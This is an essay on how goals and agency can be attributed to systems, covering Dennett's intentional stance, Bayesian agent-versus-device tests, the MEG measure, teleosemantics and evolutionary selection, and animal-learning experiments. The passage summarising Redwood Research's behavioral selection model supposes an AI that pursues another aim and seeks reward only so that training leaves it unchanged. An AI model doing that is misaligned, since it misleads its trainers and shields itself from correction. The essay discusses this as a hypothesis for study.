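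Dennett also admits that it is unclear what a thermostat wants. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so "it wants the room to be warmer" is too specific. We can say only that it wants some *A* to be more *F*. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit. Eventually only one would be left for practical purposes, though Dennett says that in principle there could always be others.

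He doesn't claim that even a person has a complete set of definite desires. When people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe and want, and two rival interpretations might predict their behaviour about equally well. He thinks that radically different interpretations that predict equally well are a negligible problem in practice for human beings.

A good record of prediction also doesn't explain why the predictions should hold in new circumstances. Rohin Shah raised this problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a summary of Dennett's view by jbkjr. Shah doubted that the intentional stance alone could support arguments about the dangers of AI, because those arguments concern what a system will do in situations nobody has observed. jbkjr replied that one can require an interpretation to predict unfamiliar cases too, but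 agreed that explaining why it would do so takes further assumptions, for instance about how the system works inside.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation. They call a system a device when an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because someone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent. It can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, but a description of its reactions would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

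The observer starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability. After watching the system, she applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each term on the right is an average over many specific hypotheses. In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle would choose each move by looking up its last move and the contents of the square in front of it. As an agent, it would want to reach one of the balloons and would usually take a best step towards it. Both hypotheses allowed for errors. These are the odds that follow from the likelihoods they report:

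| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout journey is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple set of reactions probably wouldn't have reached it.

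On another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to a different one. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds became about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. The two calculations used the same movements and differed only in what the observer assumed about agents.

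The result also depends on which goals are considered. The calculation classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the calculation didn't test this because the four goals it considered were all balloons.

The observer must also decide how to penalise complicated hypotheses. If only program length counts, she can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed amount of code that interprets its goal, much as Armstrong and Mindermann built the reflex cat, so the device hypothesis never scores much worse than the agent hypothesis. If running time counts as well, nearly everything may look like an agent, because the time spent planning isn't counted against the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting this by doubling the penalty for the goal's length.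 They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

Other formal work drops the attempt to sort systems into agents and non-agents. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), ask whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as a rational agent's beliefs, updated on new evidence by Bayes' rule. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) calls its subject "as-if" agency and includes thermostats, even if they lack something important that other agents have. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and doubts that it is possible in principle to separate agents from non-agents, as earlier work had tried to do.

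### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the intentional stance with chance instead. They propose a utility function, work out how an agent that optimised it with some amount of noise would behave, and measure how much better this predicts the actual behaviour than assuming that every option is equally likely. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function *u*,

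MEGᵤ(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σₜ ( log π′(*d*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − log(1/*n*ₜ) ) ].

Here *d*ₜ is the agent's decision at time *t*, *s*ₜ is the information it has when it decides, and *n*ₜ is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows its actual policy. The model policy π′ ranges over the noisy optimisers of *u*. For each achievable level of average utility, the noisy optimiser is the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids building unnecessary assumptions into the model. For a single decision, this gives the noisy-rationality formula again, with the probability of each option proportional to e^(β*v*), where *v* is its expected utility.

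In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each with probability one half. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes one way or the other. Let *u* be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A noisy optimiser then heads for the cheese with probability

*p* = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. Predicting by chance gives log₂ ½ = −1, so subtracting it adds 1 to the score.

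- If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is *p* = 1, the limit as β grows without bound. The score is log₂ 1 + 1 = 1 bit.
- If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is *p* = 0.8, with β = ln 2. The score is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1, or about 0.28 bits.
- If it moves at random, the best prediction is *p* = 0.5, with β = 0. The score is −1 + 1 = 0.

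MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 1 bit becomes 0.69 and 0.28 bits becomes 0.19. The score measures how strongly the behaviour supports the noisy optimiser over a random mover. Ten trips to the cheese out of ten shift the odds towards the optimiser by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Eight out of ten shift them by a factor of about seven.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit with this utility function, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point this out, and explain that they want to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, which is the same for consistent failure as for consistent success. A high score for "cheese" could therefore mean that the mouse pursues cheese or that it avoids it. For anyone who wants to separate the two, they suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

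### No cheese, and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that the definition fails when the agent can't affect whether it reaches the goal. If there is no cheese in the grid, for example, every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. Without a qualification, they argue, the definition implies that every agent is directed at everything it can't influence.

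MacDermott and colleagues answer this by proving that an agent scores zero for any utility function that its decisions can't influence. In the grid without cheese, all policies earn the same utility, so the prediction comes from the most random one, which picks a direction by chance. That prediction is no better than the chance baseline it is compared with. The answer also covers Rajcic and Søgaard's stone that craves cheese but can't move. The stone has only one option, so its highest possible score is log₂ 1 = 0.

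Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in the grid without cheese, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours remain equally goal-directed. This is true, but a tie at zero means the behaviour gives no evidence of the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness. The drawback is that a mouse that searches every corner for cheese gets the same score as one that wanders about. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole would also score zero for catching a mouse if the model covered only that evening. To find out what the searching mouse is looking for, the observer has to include other occasions when there is cheese to find.

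In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the proof may not cover this case, because it is unclear whether the mouse affects its utility by choosing between two routes to the same end. But by the definition, the score is zero if both routes have the same utility, because every policy then does equally well. The objection is stronger if the modeller counts falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes. A mouse that always goes left then scores 1 bit for a utility function that favours the left, so whether it seems to have a goal depends on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes.

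### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard's main conceptual objection is the granularity problem. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. They see no general way to tell whether an agent's goal is a given list of conditions or the same list with one more added, unless someone has already defined the goals precisely.

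MEG can distinguish two candidate goals when they predict different behaviour in a situation the agent meets. Suppose that a mouse always goes to a piece of cheddar. "Cheddar" and "any cheese" both score 1 bit, because each outcome in this grid has the same value under both goals. If a second trial offers brie on one side and nothing on the other, and the mouse always goes to the brie, "any cheese" scores 2 bits over the two trials and "cheddar" still scores 1. But "anything that smells of milk" also scores 2. Each new trial can rule out some descriptions, but others will still fit all the behaviour observed so far.

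The measure also does not reliably separate an end from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a mouse's decisions affect its hunger only through the cheese, and nothing else connects its decisions to its hunger, the mouse will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the cheese as towards relief from hunger. They regard this as an advantage, since it lets an observer find evidence of long-term goals without tracking the effects of behaviour far into the future. But in that setting, the score can't be used to determine which of the two the mouse ultimately wants.

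One experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows more directly how the utility function that best predicts a policy can differ from the goal behind it. An agent crosses a four-by-ten grid to reach a goal at the far corner, while wind may blow it towards a cliff. They computed the best policy for goal regions of one, two, three and four squares. As the region grew, the policy scored lower for the reward function used to compute it, because more ways of behaving would have done well. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that gave the highest score. This score stayed high because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better.

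If a goal is whatever best predicts the behaviour, this agent's goal was to reach the nearest squares, even though the researchers had computed its policy to reach any square in the region. A realist will say that the goal that best predicted the behaviour was not the agent's actual goal. An instrumentalist can accept the result or ask for predictions over a wider range of situations, including some where the nearest squares are blocked.

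Dennett's view gives a reason not to always expect an exact answer about what an agent wants. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer can name a number if he has to, but it would be a mistake to think he had wanted that number all along. Dennett thinks language often forces people to state desires more precisely than they hold them. A mouse can't state its desires at all, so it may want cheese without there being any fact about whether it wants cheddar.

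### Two mice

MacDermott and colleagues model one decision-maker in an environment with fixed probabilities. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the grid. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and both decide at once. Each decision depends on the other, which creates a loop in a diagram that can't have any. If the mice are competing, one might also move away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

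The propositions about MEG don't resolve this objection. Game theory can model the two mice together, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially and that the modeller has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing. One could treat the second mouse's habits as a fixed part of the environment and score the first mouse as before, but the model might predict badly once the second mouse began to respond to the first. The difficulty lies more in modelling the mice than in the mice themselves, and Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something is no evidence that it is absent.

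They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one describes how well a chosen model fits a system. They extend this conclusion to attempts to find goals inside a system, partly because of an experiment on neural network weights. They would prefer researchers to simulate agents in realistic surroundings and study how goal-directed behaviour arises there, though they don't call the existing measures useless.

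### What the observer has to choose first

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of choices that the observer makes beforehand. They identify four:

- The boundary of the system. A person who feels her way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
- What counts as the source of an action. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall. Whether a causal model identifies an agent at all can depend on which variables the modeller puts in it.
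- What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting rooms to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The observer needs some principle to exclude such goals.
- What counts as adapting. A rule that gives a different response to each situation is adaptive if any change in output counts. If only a change in the rule itself counts, it isn't.

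Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Some choices can still be better than others even though an observer has to make them, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to select among frames.

The mouse's score depends on these choices. MacDermott and colleagues warn that such scores are highly sensitive to which variables the observer measures. If the utility function may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the trivial utility function fits it perfectly. They therefore say that scoring a language model for goals about the text it produces would be uninformative. If the observer leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also depends on which situations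 the agent gets into, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the environment.

Once the observer has chosen the variables, the options, the surroundings and a candidate utility function, it is a matter of fact how much better than chance that function predicts the behaviour. Anyone who makes the same choices should get the same number. A high score therefore supports a claim about the mouse and the cheese in that model. It doesn't show whether the mouse plans, because a reflex that turned it towards the smell would also score the full bit. MacDermott and colleagues compare the mouse's behaviour with random movement, while Orseau and colleagues would also have asked whether a simple device explained it equally well.

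An observer also can't build a full goal set by collecting every candidate that scores highly. A mouse that makes several trips to the same piece of cheddar may score 1 bit on those trips for each of "cheddar", "cheese", "something that smells of milk" and "relief from hunger". But a choice between two directions can supply at most 1 bit of evidence, so listing these as four goals would count the same bit four times.

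## Does the history of selection fix what a goal is?

A mouse's trips to a piece of cheddar fit several goals equally well, but the mouse also has an evolutionary history. Its ancestors ran towards some smells and away from others, and those whose reactions led them to food left more descendants. Some people think goals are only a way of describing the behaviour that selection left behind, while others think the history of selection makes an animal's goals a matter of fact.

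### Shorthand for what worked

Suppose two frogs behave identically in every situation they meet, but one pictures a meal and plans how to get it, while the other has only reflexes. If both kinds of machinery take the same resources to grow and run, the frogs will leave the same number of offspring, and selection won't favour either. Selection keeps whatever behaviour worked, but it doesn't guarantee that anything inside a frog corresponds to what we call its goal, or that separate parts of the frog handle what it wants and what it can do.

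The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs and then tumbles, which points it in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, so it drifts towards sugar. An observer can say that the bacterium wants sugar or that it can find sugar, and both statements summarise the same rule about tumbling. On the sceptical view, a frog or a cat just has far more rules. An observer who says "it wants X" is grouping the rules that tend to end in X, and one who says "it can do Y" is describing what the rules would achieve in suitable conditions. The observer chooses the grouping. On this view there is no principled way to list all of the animal's goals, because selection produced behaviour without specifying a list of goals.

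In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr compared a migrating bird to a computer, and said that both act purposefully because something has programmed them. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* restates his idea as a function, *B* = *f*(Γ), where Γ is everything the organism senses, *B* is what it does, and *f* is its policy. By shaping *f*, natural selection "pre-decided" the organism's responses. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, describe a related view on which talk of an organism's goals is shorthand, usually for an explanation by selection. For example, stags fight for mates because stags that didn't fight left fewer offspring, which explains the fighting without reference to what any stag wants.

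However, organisms cope with situations that none of their ancestors met. *The Deliberation Model* argues that selection can't have fixed their responses in advance, so the organism must weigh several inherited goals and choose for itself. The argument relies partly on a proof that some planning problems with incomplete information are undecidable. But that proof concerns finding the best plan, and a frog needs only a rule that works well enough. A rule that selection shaped in old surroundings will also produce some response in new ones, and sometimes a good one.

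A better objection to the sceptical argument is that selection may have produced inner goals even though it doesn't guarantee them. Where conditions keep changing, an animal that represents outcomes and works out how to reach them might do better than one that needs a separate reflex for every case. Whether a particular animal does this depends on its internal mechanisms.

### Functions and mistakes

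Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander used the history of selection to defend talk of purposes. On their selected-effects account, a trait's only functions are the effects it was selected for, so its functions are facts about the past and don't depend on who is asking. The account also allows for failure, since a heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping. *Rethinking Biological Functions* contrasts this with Robert Cummins's view that a function is a causal role a part plays, which would make producing pressure waves a function of the heart too.

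Any account of goals needs room for failure. If a cat's goal were simply whatever its pounce led to, the cat could never miss.

Something can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose, which persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people is not the leak's function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea responds by listing processes that do create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. A list is less satisfying than a definition, but Shea chose these two because both build complex systems that bring about the same outcomes in varied conditions.

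Many things with functions have no goals. As Okasha points out, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Millikan and Neander get closer to goals by applying the account to the internal states that control behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that on their theory, teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys that respond to a leopard alarm by climbing trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. Each call represents the situation in which the listener's response would help it survive. A leopard alarm is therefore false when no leopard is nearby, even if every monkey climbs a tree.

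### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks its tongue at passing flies, and it will flick it at lead pellets too. Where frogs evolved there were no pellets, and the small, dark, moving things were mostly good to eat. A frog that caught a fly also caught food and a small, dark, moving thing, so its history fits all three descriptions of what it was after. But they disagree about which snaps are mistakes:

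| If the frog is after | Snapping at an edible beetle | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| a fly | mistake | mistake |
| food | success | mistake |
| a small, dark, moving thing | success | success |

Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal from the frog's eye, namely the tongue and the stomach. In the past, their actions helped frogs only when the thing they caught was food, so on her account the signal means "frog food", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. For her, its function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly but been unlucky. The signal would be mistaken if a damaged visual system produced it in response to something large and still. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander limits her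 theory to low-level, non-conceptual cognition, so it isn't meant to cover cases like a person ordering lunch.

*How Frogs See the World* argues that Millikan's answer doesn't fit the best scientific explanation of the frog's behaviour, because it includes being frog food but leaves out size, darkness and movement. This is persuasive about how a frog picks its targets, but an explanation of why frogs snap at such things at all has to mention food. Perhaps each answer is right about something different. The frog's eye may detect small, dark, moving things while the snap has the function of getting food, much as Okasha's plankton respond to light and benefit by avoiding predators.

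Jerry Fodor objects that selection can't settle which of these answers is right. In the frog's ancestral surroundings, "snap at food" and "snap at small, dark, moving things" led to the same snaps and the same number of descendants. One reply uses Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property. Suppose a toy sifts balls through small holes, and all the smallest balls are green. There is selection of green balls, but selection for smallness, because balls get through by being small. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* calls this by far the most common reply to Fodor's problem, but argues that philosophers have misused the distinction.

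The distinction helps exclude "fly". If frogs lived on the nourishment in flies, it made no difference whether that nourishment came from a fly or a beetle. But the distinction doesn't exclude either of the other two candidates, because both properties had effects. Size, darkness and movement set off the snap, and nourishment kept the frog alive. Filling a pond with pellets wouldn't settle it either. Frogs that could tell pellets from flies might spread over many generations, but that would show what selection favours in the new pond, not what it favoured in the old one.

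Fodor eventually turned his argument against Darwin's theory of evolution. Rosenberg (2013) thinks this shows that anyone who rejects a Darwinian approach to the mind must also reject Darwinian biology. He would accept both, and takes seriously the conclusion that for mental states "indeterminacy rules".

One can accept some indeterminacy without going that far. Okasha says that identifying a trait's function is partly a matter of convention, because it depends on how we divide up a causal chain of effects, and that the same is probably true of identifying a goal. The frog's history still rules out a great deal. For example, it gives us a reason to reject the hypothesis that the frog wants to avoid flies and is very bad at it, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not. The granularity problem remains, but only for a few similar descriptions of the goal.

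### Why reproduction isn't the frog's goal

The causal chain continues past food, because food keeps the frog alive and a living frog can breed. If the last effect in the chain were always the goal, every adaptation would have the same goal, and mentioning that goal wouldn't explain why frogs snap at flies while mice run towards cheese.

Frogs also don't behave as if reproduction were their goal. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides distinguish between executing adaptations and maximising fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves. An organism that maximised fitness would do whatever led to the most descendants in its present circumstances, while one that executes adaptations does what led to descendants in the past, whether or not it still works. A fitness maximiser would stop snapping at lead pellets, but the frog continues until its stomach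 is full of them.

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that fitness wasn't even the target of selection. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and owns 100 of them. One gene controls their colour, with a pale version and a dark version. Each moth carries two copies, and 36 moths have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third, which makes 36, 36 and 8 moths. If each of them contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the results are:

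- Pale: 3,600 + 1,800 = 5,400 copies. There were 120 to begin with, so the fitness of the pale version is 5,400/120 = 45.
- Dark: 1,800 + 800 = 2,600 copies. There were 80, so its fitness is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the figures 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly he favoured it. It would be odd to say that he was aiming at high fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. Pale peppered moths were once common in England, but selection favoured dark ones when soot blackened the towns, and pale ones again when the air improved. Some bacteria go through a similar cycle. Selection favours making a toxin and its antidote, then dropping the toxin once every survivor is immune, then dropping the antidote, and then making the toxin again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. When some bushes grow trunks, they shade their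 neighbours and spread, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

A critic replied to Sotala that his breeder comparison is misleading because the breeder picks a colour first, and the fitness figures follow from his choice. In nature, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are closer to what selection optimises than any particular colour is. This seems to describe correctly what different episodes of selection have in common. But it doesn't mean that the moth has a goal of reproducing, and the critic doesn't claim that it does. Sotala and the critic agree that people still have the drives that selection favoured in their ancestors, and that those drives can have different results in new surroundings.

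They dispute how much this tells us about AI. Sotala was answering the argument that evolution optimised humans for fitness, yet humans use contraception, so an AI trained for one thing may end up pursuing another. He accepts that a goal can have unintended results when its context changes, but he doubts that humans show a complete break between what selection favoured and what people want. Selection gave people separate desires for sex, for children and for protecting children, along with many others, and most people still want children. Parents also limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide. He adds that developers can keep rewarding the same thing throughout training, which evolution didn't do.

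### When is it useful to treat an organism as an agent?

Biologists often write as if animals wanted to maximise their fitness. In an example from Okasha, they explain why female rats kill malformed offspring by saying that the rats know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) discusses Okasha's condition for treating an organism this way, which is "unity of purpose". The organism's traits must all contribute to a single goal, fitness. If its genes or cells work against one another, the model is no longer appropriate, just as an economist can't usefully treat a firm as one agent if its departments work against one another. Okasha would stop describing natural selection itself as an agent, "Mother Nature", because this suggests that evolution is heading for ever better-adapted organisms.

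Veit warns that even useful talk of agents can stop biologists from thinking of other explanations. His main example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some mutants make a glue that holds them together in a mat on the surface of the broth, where there is oxygen. Other cells then appear that use the oxygen without making glue. Biologists call them cheats, and as they multiply, the mat collapses. Biologists took a while to suggest that the cheats might help the group by breaking away and founding new mats, as seeds do for a plant. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014, groups whose life cycle included cheats had higher fitness than groups from which the researchers removed them.

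The example is good evidence against calling these cells "cheats", but weaker evidence against attributing goals. Veit admits that the mistake may have been the choice of that word. Calling them "seeds" would also have described them by what they are for, and it would have suggested the right hypothesis.

Desmond and Huneman place talk of organisms as agents between shorthand and literal truth. They define an agent as a system that has a purpose, maximises the realisation of that purpose as its environment changes, and is itself a cause of the result. The last condition excludes a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. They argue that biologists haven't managed to replace explanations that treat organisms as agents, but that organisms don't have agency in the way they have mass. Following Kant, they think that rational beings can't help seeing organisms as agents. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024),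 in *Biological agency*, reject the claim that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain organisms' agency, calling it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Even if Desmond and Huneman are right, there may be no fact about which goal an organism has. People who can't help seeing a frog as an agent might still disagree about whether it is after flies or food.

### Goals without ancestors

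Barandiaran and Rama try to ground goals in how an organism works now. They start from the idea that living things keep themselves going. On this view, the heart's function is to pump, regardless of what earlier hearts did, because the rest of the body depends on its pumping and the heart depends on the rest of the body.

They extend this from organs to behaviour. A habit maintains itself, as a river deepens the bed that guides it. One habit alone is more like a parasite than an agent, but an animal has many habits that support or disrupt one another. Goals guide which patterns of sensing and moving the animal uses, and they are nested, so reaching for a cup may be part of getting a drink. For behaviour to be goal-directed, the animal must start an action in relation to the goal, adjust it when something gets in the way, and register success, persist or give up as appropriate.

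For Barandiaran and Rama, error is a failure of coordination within this web. In their example, a baby who has found a toy several times in one place, A, watches someone hide it in another place, B, and still reaches for A. They explain the error by a conflict between the baby's goals and its established patterns of movement, and this explanation doesn't depend on what selection favoured in the baby's ancestors.

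This helps the account explain goals that a creature acquires during its life. It also implies that an exact copy of a frog, formed by chance and without ancestors, would have the same goals as the frog. For the original frog, the account seems to favour food over small, dark, moving things as the goal, since the frog's body depends on being fed. But a frog that keeps snapping at pellets doesn't register that it has failed to get food, so it is unclear whether the snap meets the account's conditions for having food as its goal. Habits can also support one another while harming the body. Smoking may fit well into the rest of someone's day, and what counts as going wrong then depends on whether we consider the organisation of his behaviour or of his body.

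### Learning as a kind of selection

Like natural selection, learning keeps what worked, but it does so within one lifetime. Butlin uses learning to explain why some machine-learning systems have goals and others have only functions. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned from correctly labelled examples. Training preserved the settings that produced correct labels, so those settings have a function. But AlexNet's answer never affected which image came next, and it couldn't learn to give one answer for the sake of a later one.

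DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games, received only the state of the screen and changes in the score. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and adjusts each estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose that one move earns 1 point and ends the game, while another earns nothing but leads to a state where the next move earns 10 and ends it. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the second move rises towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the system learns to give up the quick point. Butlin argues that systems like DQN have goals because they come to produce outputs for what those outputs lead to.

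On Butlin's account, two systems can have the same policy while only one has goals. Engineers could record everything DQN does and train a second network to copy it, in the way AlexNet learned its labels. Butlin holds that the copy isn't an agent, because its learning never responded to the consequences of its actions. For Dennett, the copy would have the same goals as the original, since attributing them would predict its behaviour equally well. By the same test, Butlin holds that a language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, but his criterion allows that one could be if further training rewarded it for the results of a whole series of outputs.

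The test is better at showing whether a system has goals than which goals it has. If a game's score rises only when the player collects a coin, training favours collecting coins and raising the score equally, just as selection favoured both catching food and catching small, dark, moving things. Butlin also says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what psychologists mean when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit.

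The AI safety organisation Redwood Research predicts AI systems' motivations using what it calls the behavioral selection model, which rests on the assumption that training strengthens whatever leads to rewarded behaviour. Several motivations can earn reward equally well. An AI might want reward itself, want something else and seek reward so that training leaves it unchanged, or have a patchwork of narrower drives that happen to earn reward. Redwood uses "motivation" to describe how inputs lead to outputs, whatever the mechanism, so a system made entirely of reflexes could have a motivation in this sense if it produced the right outputs.

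## Does defining goals by cognitive processes settle the matter?

Under a cognitive-process definition, an act is goal-directed if two representations together cause it: one of an outcome (the goal) as wanted, and one of the act as bringing that outcome about. Unlike Redwood's broad use of "motivation", this definition excludes systems made entirely of reflexes, because it makes having a goal depend on what produces the behaviour.

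Someone who takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and thinks it will keep her dry meets this definition. Someone who takes one every day, whatever the weather, may not, although their behaviour would look the same on a rainy morning.

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that seems to have a goal when you watch its behaviour, but not when you look inside it. The robot moves forward, sweeps a camera across the scene and checks the average colour of the image. If the image is blue enough, the robot fires a laser at the blue area and then moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue objects. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram in front of it, the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, without effect, every time. If someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, the robot doesn't resist, and afterwards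 it shoots yellow things.

Alexander then gives the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence and explains holograms to it. The robot keeps shooting the hologram, because nothing the module learns affects the code that fires the laser. That code detects blue, but it contains no representation of a world with less blue, or of what the laser does. Alexander therefore denies that the robot is minimising anything. He also rejects more complicated goals, such as minimising whatever looks blue except holograms, because they only fit a curve to the robot's behaviour. The people who built the robot may have had the goal of getting rid of blue things.

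The hologram and the lens are behavioural tests, so Dennett could also have stopped attributing the goal after seeing the results. But someone who reads the program can do so before anyone runs the tests. Nobody can yet read a rat's cognitive processes in this way, so psychologists have had to design behavioural tests like the hologram.

### Making the food disgusting

A want explains behaviour only together with a belief. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. An experimenter can partly overcome this problem by changing either the want or the belief while keeping the other fixed.

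Outcome devaluation changes how much an animal wants an outcome. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. After some of the rats ate the pellets, the researchers injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, and these rats came to eat fewer pellets. Other rats were given the pellets and made ill at separate times. When the rats got the lever back, the ones that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

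Pressing the lever brought no pellets during this last test, so the rats had never pressed it and received a pellet they disliked. If they had, a reflex that weakens after bad results would have explained the change. They had learned at different times that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets were bad, and they had to combine the two.

After long training, rats keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want. In a later experiment by Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not. Psychologists call such pressing a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers it without any representation of the pellet. If goals are defined by cognitive processes, the same movement can therefore have a goal early in training and none later.

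Wanting an outcome also takes experience. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them, then tested them hungry and without reward. Hunger had no detectable effect on how fast they pressed unless they had already eaten that food while hungry, in which case they pressed more. Apparently hunger makes a rat work harder for a food only after the rat has learned how good that food is to eat when hungry.

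### Giving the food away

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before and changes what the act brings about. Suppose that in each second a rat gets a pellet with probability 0.05 if it presses the lever, and never gets one otherwise. The effect of pressing is

Δ*P* = P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05.

The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, also with probability 0.05, in the seconds when the rat doesn't press. Now Δ*P* = 0, although a pellet follows each press as often as before. If pellets strengthen whatever movement precedes them, the rat should keep pressing. If it presses because it represents pressing as a way of getting pellets, it should slow down, and in such experiments rats do. They might slow down just because they are busy eating, so more careful versions use two levers and two foods, and give away only one of the foods.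 The rats mainly reduce their pressing on the lever that earns the free food.

This also suggests why habits form. According to Dickinson, habit formation depends less on the amount of training than on whether the animal still experiences a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A well-trained rat that presses quickly and constantly rarely experiences what happens when it doesn't press. Even brief training favours habit if the rate of reward depends little on the rate of pressing.

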